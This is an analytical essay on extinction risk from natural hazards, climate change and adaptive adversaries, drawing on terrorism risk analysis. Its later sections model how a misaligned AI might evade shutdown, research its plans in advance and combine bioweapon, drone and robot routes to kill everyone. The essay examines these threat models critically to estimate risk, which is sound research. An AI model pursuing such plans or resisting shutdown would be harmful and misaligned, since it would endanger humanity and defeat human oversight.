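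Some critics accept much of this but think the emphasis is wrong. *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) reports that about half the mentions of emissions scenarios in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts were of the most extreme ones, which many experts now consider implausible. Burgess and colleagues also reject the scenario behind the figure of two billion people in extreme heat, because it assumes no climate policy and continued heavy reliance on coal in 2100. They prefer a scenario with 2.1 °C to 3.5 °C of warming, close to current projections. Economic models of such a world predict losses of roughly 2% to 15% of global output by 2100, while average incomes in most countries more than double even on pessimistic assumptions about growth.

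Burgess and colleagues also worry about what frightened governments might do, and recall that predictions in the 1960s and 1970s of disastrous overpopulation helped bring about forced sterilisation. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, fear that talk of catastrophe could make people feel hopeless and stop them from acting.

*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp and colleagues, 2022) argues that a catastrophe does not require extreme emissions. The climate might respond more strongly than expected, the effects of a given amount of warming might be worse than expected, societies might be fragile, or people might respond badly. Together with emissions, these are five layers of risk. If each independently has a 99% chance of turning out without catastrophe, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%.

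This calculation is weaker than it looks because the 99% is an assumption and a bad result in any one layer is treated as enough to cause a catastrophe. If a catastrophe required bad results in all five layers, with the other assumptions unchanged, its chance would be 1 in 10 billion. The true chance is somewhere in between, and the layers are not independent, as Kemp and colleagues acknowledge. They also define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, which would leave about six billion people alive.

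Nobody has described a convincing way for the warming now expected to kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill both judged the direct risk of extinction to be very low. Huggel and colleagues note that none of the key risks the IPCC identified in its previous round of reports amounts to a threat to human civilisation. Kemp and colleagues could fairly reply that few people have looked for a way warming could cause extinction. But extinction is also doubtful because even the coolest inhabited places would have to become unliveable. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, mention 20 °C of warming, over seven times the current projection for 2100, as enough to make the planet largely uninhabitable.

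The case for warming as a contributor to extinction is stronger. Warming could make war between nuclear powers more likely, help diseases spread to new areas, or use up food reserves that people would need after a volcanic eruption. In the formula p = c × g × e, it would raise the numbers for other threats even if its own e stayed close to zero. Several mass extinctions seem to have involved such combinations. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck a world already under stress from vast volcanic eruptions in India. How much warming adds to the other dangers is unknown, so the possibility is a good reason for the research that Kemp and colleagues propose but not yet evidence of a large risk of extinction.

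### Asteroids

A large asteroid would destroy everything near the impact, but most deaths would happen later and farther away. The impact would throw dust and sulphur compounds high into the atmosphere, where they would block sunlight. Plants would stop growing, and people would starve once they had eaten their stored food. Humans would go extinct only if the darkness lasted longer than every food supply on Earth.

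Willis and colleagues estimate that an asteroid about 30 metres across, which could devastate a city, strikes roughly once a century. One about 300 metres across could devastate a country and strikes about every 100,000 years. One about three kilometres across would cause destruction worldwide and strikes about every ten million years. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres across. Ord thinks another of that size would threaten human extinction, although some researchers believe groups of people would survive.

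Asteroids at least one kilometre across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which implies a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins put the chance for the coming century at only 1 in 120,000, because astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of these asteroids and found that the known ones are very unlikely to hit.

If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for the Earth many years in advance, engineers could try to push it slightly off course or break it up, though these methods are still experimental. With less time, governments could evacuate the area of impact and store food for the years when dust and soot would block sunlight. An asteroid follows the same path whether or not anyone is planning to deflect it, so engineers could calculate what was needed and try again if the first attempt failed.

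### Supervolcanoes

A supereruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. As with an asteroid, the global danger comes from particles that dim the sun and ruin harvests. The frequency of supereruptions is very uncertain. Willis and colleagues estimate one about every 15,000 years, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates from one every 17,000 years to one every 1.1 million years. Volcanologists know of no credible way to prevent an eruption, but governments could use any warning to evacuate the region and stockpile food.

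The largest eruption of the past two million years was at Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Recent evidence suggests that it did not almost wipe out humanity, as some scientists used to think because genetic evidence suggested that the population had shrunk at about that time. Sediment from Lake Malawi contains no sign of a severe volcanic winter in East Africa, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most other great apes did not suffer a population crash. A short disaster followed by a quick recovery might not show up in these records, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that volcanologists doubt any single eruption could cause human extinction.

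Flood basalts, outpourings of lava that last for hundreds of thousands of years, are more dangerous. Scientists believe they played a major part in three of the five great mass extinctions, but flood basalts occur only once every 20 to 30 million years.

### How survival so far limits the natural risk

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues asked how high the total risk of extinction from natural hazards could be, given that humans have already survived for at least 200,000 years. This approach includes hazards that nobody has discovered, which adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards would miss.

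Let m be the chance of extinction in any one year. The chance of surviving that year is 1 − m, and the chance of surviving T years in a row is (1 − m)^T. When m is small, this is almost exactly:

chance of survival = exp(−mT)

The higher the annual extinction rate m, the less likely humans were to survive this long. If T is 200,000 years, their chance of survival was 10% when mT is 2.3, since exp(−2.3) is about 0.1. That makes m about 1 in 87,000 a year, and any higher rate puts the chance below 10%. The chance falls to one in a million when mT is 13.8, which makes m about 1 in 14,000 a year. A rate higher than that is almost impossible to reconcile with human survival.

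These figures are upper limits, and the real risk may be far lower. The 10% is the chance that humanity would have survived if the rate were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the rate is higher than that. If the rate varied over time, the same limit applies to its average.

A longer record gives a tighter limit. Fossils from Morocco suggest that *Homo sapiens* may be 315,000 years old, which lowers the 10% limit to about 1 in 137,000. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, goes back about two million years, which gives a limit of 1 in 870,000. This figure is more questionable because several of those species died out even though the genus survived.

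The same reasoning applies to supereruptions. If they happen every 17,000 years, people have lived through about a dozen of them. If each one had been likely to kill everybody, the species would almost certainly be extinct.

### The objection that only survivors can ask

The problem with this argument is that a long record of survival might reflect luck rather than safety. However dangerous the past was, anyone looking back on it must belong to a species that survived.

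Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that this could bias the result and try to measure by how much. Their simplest model has a fixed chance each year that humans develop the ability to date fossils and reason about their own survival. Suppose this took a million years on average, while extinction took only a thousand. Most human species would die out before they asked the question. Almost all of the few that did ask it would have a short history, of about a thousand years, because hardly any would last much longer. People who look back on 200,000 years are therefore still unlikely to have faced a risk that high.

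In this model, even the most severe bias raises the limits only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

The answer fails if science could not have arisen early. If it always took almost exactly 200,000 years, everyone able to ask about the danger would see a survival record of that length, however great the danger had been, so the record would be worthless as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million. Anyone who believes that humans were that lucky has to explain why they could not have been lucky enough to develop science sooner. There is also evidence that people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

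A sceptic could respond that making art is very different from doing science. Large farming societies arose only after the climate became stable about 12,000 years ago, and if science depended on farming, starting science early may have been much harder than the model assumes. The better defence of the limit is that other evidence agrees with it and is less affected by this bias. The fossil record suggests that a typical mammal species has a yearly extinction risk of at most about 1 in 560,000, and the extinction of an unrelated mammal long ago would have had little effect on whether people exist to study it. Mass extinctions are much rarer, with 18 in the past 541 million years.

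### Why the limit does not apply to AI

The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller over the 200,000 years. It therefore excludes climate change, which is new and comes from human activity, as well as engineered pathogens and AI. Humans survived those 200,000 years without facing any of these dangers, so their survival doesn't show that the risk from them is low.

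The same formula gives very little information about newer dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so setting T = 81 rules out, at the 10% level, only a yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 35. Advanced AI has a much shorter record, and its abilities are changing so quickly that even a long record would be a poor guide to future risk.

Because natural risk is low, a new threat such as AI could exceed it without being very likely, but this doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit that this part of their argument is far more speculative.

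Some natural dangers have also changed. Diseases now travel further, and a government might mistake a small asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that early humans did not depend on the fragile systems that support people today. The old record is still slightly useful in these cases. Anyone who thinks natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous than the most cautious limit allows, or 870 times more dangerous than the strictest limit allows.

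## Threats that choose compared with threats that strike at random

Unlike an asteroid, a terrorist who sees guards at one building can attack another. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, risk analysts have argued about whether methods designed for earthquakes and reactor accidents also work against people who make such choices. Misaligned AI raises the same question of whether an adaptive adversary differs in kind from a natural hazard.

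The standard method is probabilistic risk assessment, in which an analyst lists the ways something could go wrong and estimates the probability and consequences of each. Paté-Cornell's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025) traces one of its first detailed uses to the safety of nuclear power plants in the 1970s. In an invented example, a reactor's cooling pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking each year, the backup pump then has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the building then has a 1 in 10 chance of leaking. Multiplying these gives a 1 in a million chance each year of a leak by this route. The analyst then adds up the figures for every route. Much of the difficulty is in spotting dependencies between failures. An earthquake could break the pipe and the pump together, which would make losing both far more likely than the 1 in 100,000 found by multiplying their separate probabilities.

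The formula p = c × g × e is a very simple probabilistic risk assessment of extinction, so criticisms of the method apply to it too.

### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment of bioterrorism that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. Dozens of experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, including the terrorists' own decisions, such as which target to choose. The department then asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the work.

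In 2008, a National Academies review committee objected in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* that the department had modelled terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events. In the department's model, the probability that terrorists would choose a particular attack did not depend on how much harm it would do.

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five members of the committee, imagines applying the department's method to the attacks of 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center as a target and another to their choosing aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have given a figure so small that the risk looked insignificant.

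That comparison is slightly unfair, because a complete assessment adds up many scenarios and the total could still be large. But the total will be too low if attackers choose well. Suppose that terrorists could attack any one of 100 targets, and that an attack would kill ten people at 99 of them and 3,000 at the other. An analyst who thinks every target equally likely will expect an attack to kill about 40 people, but terrorists who know which target is which and want to kill as many people as possible will kill 3,000.

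An attacker who knows how much damage each option would do can always do at least as much as a random strike would on average, because the largest number in a list is never smaller than the average. The difference depends on how unequal the options are. If an attack would kill ten people at any of 100 targets, it makes no difference whether terrorists choose the target carefully or at random.

The committee advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), by another committee, covered the department's methods more broadly. It found them adequate for decisions about natural disasters but not yet for anything else, because nobody had tested how valid and reliable they were. Methods for studying natural hazards can draw on historical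 records and the laws of physics, and the council called them reasonably mature.

### Giving the attacker a turn

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) proposed a model in which a defender and an attacker take turns. The defender invests in protection, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender responds. Chance still affects whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how many people it harms, but the model does not treat the attacker's decision as random.

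The National Academies committee had described a similar model, in which the attacker sees the defender's investments before choosing. If d is the defence, a is the attack and m is the response, the defender has to solve:

min(d) max(a) min(m) [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

This is easiest to work out from right to left. The first step is to find, for each combination of defence and attack, the response that leaves the least damage. The second is to find, for each defence, the attack that does the most damage even after the best response. The last is to choose the defence whose worst attack does the least damage.

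For example, suppose a government can pay for guards at a port or for emergency medical teams, but not both. Without either, an attack would kill 100 people at the port or 80 at a railway station. Guards would cut deaths at the port to 10 but would not protect the station, while medical teams would halve deaths at either place. If the government pays for guards, the attacker goes to the station and kills 80 people. If it pays for medical teams, the attacker goes to the port and kills 50, so the medical teams are the better choice.

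If the threat is an accident instead of an attacker, with a 90% chance of happening at the port and 10% at the station, the guards are better. The expected toll is 17 with guards (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 80) and 49 with medical teams (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40).

According to Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, Parnell said that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them. He and his co-authors demonstrated their model on invented data, so their study does not show how large the error is in practice.

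The committee's version is also deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that attackers want exactly what defenders most fear. The committee pointed out that a defender would do better against an attacker with some other aim, and a misaligned AI might well have one. If it attacked only to stop humans from interfering, it would have no reason to prefer the plan that killed the most people.

### The case for ordinary probabilities

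Ezell and colleagues defended the ordinary method in a 2010 article, *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They recommended calculating the risk from terrorism like this:

risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × consequences if it does

They argued that every probability depends on what the person making the estimate knows, and that this is as true of terrorism as of natural hazards. On this view, a seismologist who does not know when the next earthquake will come can express that uncertainty as a probability, and so can an intelligence analyst who does not know where terrorists will strike. Using probabilities for both also helps governments divide their money between terrorism, floods and many other dangers, which is hard to do sensibly without a common measure.

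Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists can use the estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and a terrorist group learns the ranking. It avoids the top two because the defenders may be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they would probably fail, and carries out the one in the middle. The attacks the experts thought most likely now have no chance of happening. A less confident group might attempt whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed. In that case any ranking would come true, even a random one. Keeping the estimates secret only partly solves the problem, because terrorists can learn a lot from seeing where the guards are.

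The "chance that it succeeds" is also hard to estimate, because it depends on the attackers' patience as well as on the defences. If defences vary from day to day, a group can wait until its chances are good. A group that accepts a 50% chance will attack sooner and fail more often than one that waits for 95%. The failures of impatient attackers are therefore a poor guide to what a patient one could do.

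Defenders can draw the wrong conclusion even from a long record of attacks. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, 505 of 1,100 type A attacks have succeeded, or 46%, compared with 110 of 1,011 type B attacks, or 11%. Type A has the higher overall rate because skilled attackers carried out most of the A attacks, while unskilled attackers carried out nearly all of the B attacks. The skilled attackers succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, and the unskilled ones in 5% and 10%. Type B is about twice as likely to work for either group, so strengthening the defences against A makes matters worse if it drives attackers to B. Data on natural hazards can mislead in the same way, but with terrorists, strengthening the defences can itself change who attempts which type of attack.

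### When the attacker knows something the defender does not

Brown and Cox also wanted to show that probabilistic risk assessment can produce bad recommendations when the attacker never sees the results. In their main example, a terrorist group has the resources to carry out only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Without defences, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which would cut its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut the death toll of either to 200,000. The group cares only about success, so it will choose whichever plan is more likely to work.

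If the group cannot learn anything more, it will choose B, and the defender should guard heavily against B. This saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000). Guarding lightly against both plans saves only 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000).

Now suppose the group can research plan B and find out for certain whether it would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the group carries it out. There is a 40% chance that it would not, in which case the group switches to plan A, which has a 30% chance of success. Guarding only against B still saves:

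0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives

Splitting the defence now saves:

(0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000 lives

Splitting the defence is now better by 36,000 lives, even though the defender knows nothing new and B is still the more likely attack. The difference comes from cases where B has a fatal flaw. A group unaware of the flaw would attempt B and fail, but a group that has found it switches to A, and a defender who guarded only against B has no protection against A.

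The research also raises the group's chance of success from 60% to 72%, because the group gets a second chance when B would have failed. For a defender who guards only against B, expected deaths triple from 60,000 to 180,000.

Brown and Cox then let the group research both plans. It attempts only a plan that it knows will work, and they assume that it chooses A if both would. The chance of attack A is then 30%, the chance of attack B is 42% (0.7 × 0.6), and there is a 28% chance of no attack. Their figures imply these expected death tolls:

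| What the group can research | Guard only against A | Guard only against B | Guard lightly against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If a defender does not know which plans the group can research, and therefore which row of the table applies, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Here that means guarding lightly against both plans. Compared with guarding only against B, this results in 60,000 more expected deaths if the group can research neither plan, but 198,000 fewer if it can research both.

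Research matters only if it could change the group's choice. Suppose it could move the estimate for B only to 40% or 80%, and the estimate for A only to 25% or 35%. B's estimate would be higher in every case, so guarding only against B would still be right.

The group in this example ignores the defences. If it could see them and wanted to kill as many people as possible, it would have an advantage even without research. A defender who guarded only against B would drive the group to A, with an expected toll of 300,000. Guarding lightly against both would keep the expected toll to 120,000.

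### Where to put the defences

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out in *Nature plays with dice* how to divide a limited budget among several sites. The best policy is to spend where each unit of money prevents the most harm when threats strike at random, but to spread the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when a strategist chooses the target.

In an invented example, a disaster would kill 100 people at site X or 80 at site Y if neither were protected. The defender has five units of spending, each of which saves ten people at X or five at Y. Against a flood equally likely to strike either site, all five units should go to X, which cuts the toll there to 50 and makes the average 65. But an attacker who can choose the site would then strike Y and kill 80. The best defence against that attacker is to spend three units at X and two at Y. The toll is then 70 at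 either site, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them.

Golany and colleagues note that neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion to what is at stake. In this example, that practice would put about 2.8 units at X and 2.2 at Y. A flood would then kill about 71 on average, and a strategist could kill about 72, so proportional division is the wrong policy for both dangers.

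Real attackers look for weak points. The National Academies committee cites the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, in which the bomb entered the airline network in Malta, on an airline with minimal security. Two larger airports then let it through because each assumed someone had already inspected the bag.

Attackers can also decide how hard to try. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, found that stronger defences can lead an attacker to put in more effort, to make up for the lower chance of success, or less effort, because the attack is no longer worth it. Reinforcing buildings does not change the strength of an earthquake. Zhuang and Bier offer their model for general insight and warn that its quantities are often hard to estimate.

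### Weaknesses that only an adversary has

Unlike an asteroid, an adversary has goals and beliefs that people can sometimes influence. The National Academies committee noted that terrorists fear capture more than death, even when they are willing to die in an attack, so defenders can deter them by making capture look more likely. Good defences may also force terrorists to divide their efforts among more possible attacks, which gives the authorities more chances to detect them.

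Zhuang and Bier mention another form of deterrence, which is to give the attacker something better to do with the same resources. Negotiation can work in a similar way.

Defenders can also mislead an attacker about how well they could respond. The committee thought secrecy worthwhile only if knowing the truth would change which attack looked best to the attacker. If defenders hide their ability to limit the harm from the most tempting attack, terrorists might waste their effort on it. Deterrence usually requires defenders to reveal what they can do. Brown and Cox suggest that they publish credible information about their research and countermeasures, so that attackers stop believing they can find a weakness everyone else has missed.

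Brown and Cox also argue that better information for attackers may reduce the threat, because a group that can research both plans sometimes calls off its attack. In their example, however, the group calls off only attacks that would have failed, so learning more never lowers its chance of success. That chance is 72% whether it researches both plans or only plan B, and 60% if it can research neither. The defender also sees fewer failed attempts, which might have served as a warning. Information would make a successful attack less likely if the attacker learned from it that a potentially successful plan was not worth carrying out.

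Nuclear war, unlike an asteroid impact, can result from a misread warning, because deterrence depends on what each side believes. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) explains that the risk of nuclear war depends partly on how well deterrence works, and that missing or inaccurate information in a crisis can increase the danger to both sides.

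It is unclear how far these weaknesses would apply to a misaligned AI. A system that needs to keep running to pursue its goal has something to lose, so people might be able to deter it or bargain with it. But a threat to shut it down works only if the system believes people would notice an attack in time and be able to shut it down. If it expected to win quickly, it would have little reason to believe either. Deterrence would also weaken as a catastrophe went on, because fewer people would be left to carry out any threat.

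### Is the difference one of kind or of degree?

Later work suggests that each side in the dispute between Ezell and Brown was partly right. Most game-theoretic models of an adversary assume that each side knows the other's aims, beliefs and options. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides try to hide such things. In their alternative, the analyst works through the decision from the attacker's side, assigns a range of probabilities to everything unknown about the attacker, and arrives at a probability for each possible attack. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) also describe this method in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*.

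The attacker may also be trying to predict the defender's choices, so the analyst may need to estimate what the attacker thinks the defender will do, what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop adding levels when they run out of information and treat the rest as unknown.

Suppose the defender in Brown and Cox's example does not know whether the group can research plan B, and puts the chance at q. Guarding only against B saves 540,000 lives in either case. Splitting the defence saves 480,000 if the group cannot do the research and 576,000 if it can. The average for splitting is 480,000 + 96,000q, so splitting is better if q is above 62.5%. The calculation uses only ordinary probabilities, as Ezell and colleagues would want, but it gives the right answer only because it allows for what the attacker might find out, as Brown and Cox insisted.

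Someone still has to estimate q. Brown and Cox dismissed expert forecasts of what other countries and political leaders will do, citing research that found them slightly less useful than random guesses. The National Academies study of nuclear risk, however, reports that some forecasters are much better than others at predicting political events, and that the best often beat intelligence experts who have access to secret information. It also cautions that forecasting is harder for events as rare as nuclear attacks, and an AI takeover would be rarer still.

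Many analysts now treat probabilistic risk assessment and the methods for intelligent adversaries as related. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) applied several of these methods to one problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. It describes the methods for intelligent adversaries as extensions of decision analysis and game theory that show how the risk shifts when an attacker adapts. Parnell and his co-authors still wanted to use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate what adversaries can do, how vulnerable their targets are and how bad an attack would be. The 2023 study lists probabilistic risk assessment as a useful method, alongside game theory and adversarial risk analysis.

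Adversaries still differ in kind from natural hazards in how they respond to defences. The chance that an asteroid strikes a particular city does not depend on how well the city has prepared. Unlike an evolving pathogen, an adversary can respond to a defence it only expects, or to the defender's estimate of the risk. Collecting more data on past attacks would not remove this difference, because the next attacker may have read the same data.

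The ability to choose adds nothing when every option is equally harmful and equally likely to work, but it added 12 percentage points to the chance of success when Brown and Cox's group researched plan B. An adversary is not necessarily more dangerous than a natural hazard. A brilliant strategist with a rifle threatens humanity far less than an asteroid ten kilometres across. To overcome the limits that have kept natural hazards from causing human extinction, an adaptive adversary would also need enough power to carry out its plans.

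There is little evidence for the size of the effect, because the main examples use invented numbers. The models also describe human attackers, usually with few options and limited money. An AI that could think of more plans, and test them more thoroughly, would gain more from being able to choose. For example, if an AI has ten plans, each with an independent 10% chance of working, and picks one without any research, it has a 10% chance of success. If it can find out in advance which plans would work, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This calculation leaves out the possibility of combining several plans.

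This calculation could easily exaggerate the danger. The plans might all share a flaw, and some flaws can only be found by attempting a plan. Defenders can also do research, with help from AI, and may block the best plans first. It is also unclear whether a misaligned AI would pursue the same goals consistently, as the attackers in these models do. According to the 2023 study, that assumption suits governments and organised groups better than lone attackers or apocalyptic sects.

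A larger problem with applying these models to extinction is that most of them assume the attacker needs to succeed only once, at a place it chooses, so the weakest point matters most. This fairly describes how a catastrophe might begin, and it suggests that an adaptive adversary would have a higher c than a natural hazard of similar power. But to kill everyone, the adversary would have to succeed everywhere, including against the best-protected people. It could plan for their shelters, but attacking only the easiest targets would not be enough.

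## Attacking by several routes at once

An adversary might have several attack routes, or separate ways of causing mass death. It could treat them as alternatives, so that only one has to work, or combine them, so that each kills people the others missed.

An adversary with two weapons could use both on the same day, but natural hazards seldom combine like this because nothing coordinates them. If a supereruption happens every 17,000 years on average and an asteroid at least a kilometre across hits every 500,000 years, the chance of such an asteroid hitting within ten years before or after a given supereruption is 20 in 500,000, or 1 in 25,000. The two would coincide this closely about once every 425 million years.

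### The argument that one success is enough

Writers on AI call a risk disjunctive if any of several things could bring it about. Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes many ways for things to go wrong, "any one of which could lead to disaster". An AI might become dangerous and escape human control in various ways, and might turn on people at various points. In a 2018 summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala complains that most discussion assumes a single story, in which one research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, list several dozen scenarios and conclude that no single simple strategy would prevent them all.

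In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks most possible outcomes are ruinous and few paths avoid them. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a similar point about ability. An AI could have many advantages over human scientists, such as speed, and these "individually suffice" for it to overtake them quickly.

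Most of these writers are counting ways the world could end up with a dangerous AI, not weapons that one AI could use. A long list of such routes to a dangerous AI is a reason to expect a higher c, the chance that a threat gets past prevention. It is little evidence about whether a particular AI would have several ways to kill everyone.

*On AI Doom*, a 2026 blog post, comes closer to that claim in its summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. According to the summary, there are "innumerable possibilities", many of which people cannot conceive of, so arguing about any one of them misses the point. The post compares people to chimpanzees who prepare for swords and then meet guns. The argument is a fair reply to anyone who thinks ruling out one route makes humanity safe. But it doesn't show how likely the unknown routes are to work, or whether they would all fail for the same reason.

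Some published scenarios combine routes. *Extinction Attacks* describes one by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which a biological weapon kills "almost everyone" and drones kill the rest. In another, from *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI that already controls one country uses biological weapons, nuclear weapons and swarms of robots against the others. Josh Clymer's scenario, also described in *Extinction Attacks*, stops after a biological attack that leaves 3% of humanity, about 250 million people, alive and powerless.

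### How much extra routes add

Suppose an adversary has three routes, each with a 10% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.9^3, or 73%, so the chance that at least one works is 27%.

The routes may all depend on the same thing, however. For example, each might require the AI to keep its plans secret, or to run power stations without human workers. Suppose the AI has this shared capability with probability 0.3, and that each route then works with probability one third. Each route on its own still has a 10% chance (0.3 × 1/3), but the chance that at least one works is now:

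0.3 × [1 − (2/3)^3] = 0.21

If the routes stand or fall together, the chance is 10%, and having three is no better than having one.

The gap widens as routes are added. Ten independent routes give a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten that depend on the shared capability give a 29% chance, and adding more of them can't raise it above 30%, because each failure makes it more likely that the capability is missing. If the first route fails, the second has only a 7% chance of working, and if that fails too, the third has a 5% chance.

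Dependence has the opposite effect on the chance that every route works:

| How the three routes are related | At least one works | All three work |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27% | 0.1% |
| Dependent on one shared capability | 21% | 1.1% |
| Stand or fall together | 10% | 10% |

An adversary that needs only one route to succeed therefore does best if the routes are independent, whereas one that needs each route to kill the people who survive the others does best if they succeed together. So an argument that uses the 27% from the first row can't also assume that all three routes would work.

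An average of 0.3 routes succeed in every row of the table. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about losses: dependence between routes does not change the expected total, provided the routes do not alter one another's effects. It does change how often severe losses coincide, which is what matters for extinction.

Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* repeats a list by Bostrom of what a superintelligent AI might do, which includes hacking software across the world, manipulating people, making a fortune and inventing weapons. These routes are not independent, because they all come from being far more intelligent than people. Several would probably work for an AI with that advantage, but perhaps none would work without it. So a long list of routes adds less to the chance of success than its length suggests. The list is better evidence that an AI able to succeed at all might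 succeed in several ways at once.

Defences can share weaknesses too. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that defences that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications or institutions, so the number of defences matters less than what they depend on. A single power cut might then let attacks by three routes succeed, even if each route has a different defence.

### Who survives more than one disaster

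Combining routes has a dramatic effect on the number of survivors if each route spares people at random. Suppose that three disasters each spare 1% of the people they could reach. If surviving one has no bearing on surviving the next, the number left out of 8.2 billion is:

8.2 billion × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 8,200

By Rodriguez's estimate, a population that small would probably die out. But if the same isolated people escape all three disasters, 82 million remain, the same number as after the first.

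The second figure is the more realistic starting point, because the things that save people from one disaster often save them from others. A family on a remote island with a year's food is more likely than a family in a capital city to escape a pandemic, a nuclear war and a breakdown of trade. For 8,200 to be right, the people who survived the first disaster would have to be no better placed than anyone else to survive the second. According to AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, forecasters in a tournament on existential risk pointed out that large populations already live in remote and harsh places, and could survive a nuclear or biological attack directed by an AI. (AISafety.info itself expects that an AI in full control would kill them later, as a side effect of its industry.)

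A little overlap between the groups of survivors is enough to change the result. Suppose that 820,000 people, one in a hundred of those who survive each disaster, live somewhere that none of the three can reach, and that everyone else's chances of surviving each disaster are independent. About 828,000 people then survive all three. Nearly all of them come from the protected group, so the total depends mostly on the size of that group and hardly at all on how deadly each disaster is to everyone else.

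An adversary could try to choose routes that different people would survive. If each route alone would leave 82 million survivors but nobody would survive both, the two together would kill everyone. Independence between the routes is therefore not the worst case. Natural hazards could combine in this way only by accident.

But an adversary can choose only among the routes it has. Distance, stored food and little contact with other people give some protection against most of them, and the routes that get around this protection may be the hardest to carry out. An adversary that waits to see who survives the first attack can aim the second at them, but it also gives them time to prepare. If it launches everything at once, it keeps the surprise but has to guess whom the attacks will miss.

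### The argument that many steps must succeed

Each route also consists of several steps, all of which must succeed. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a risk conjunctive if several conditions must all hold, and gives Joseph Carlsmith's analysis of power-seeking AI as an example. A conjunctive risk is no more likely than its least likely condition, while a disjunctive risk, which needs only one of its conditions to hold, is at least as likely as the most likely of them.

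If a route has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole route has an 11% chance of working (0.8^10). With a 50% chance at each step, that falls to about 1 in 1,000. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence, because showing that an AI could cause serious harm does not show that the harm would spread, that attempts to stop it would fail or that no one would survive.

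Both arguments can be true at once, because an adversary may have several routes that each consist of many steps. They lead people to different conclusions partly because someone can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, or almost certain by listing enough ways for it to happen.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also assumes that the adversary gets only one try at each. If it can try each 50% step three times, its chance of getting past that step is 87.5%, and its chance of completing all ten rises from about 0.1% to 26%. But repeated attempts take time, and each one may attract attention.

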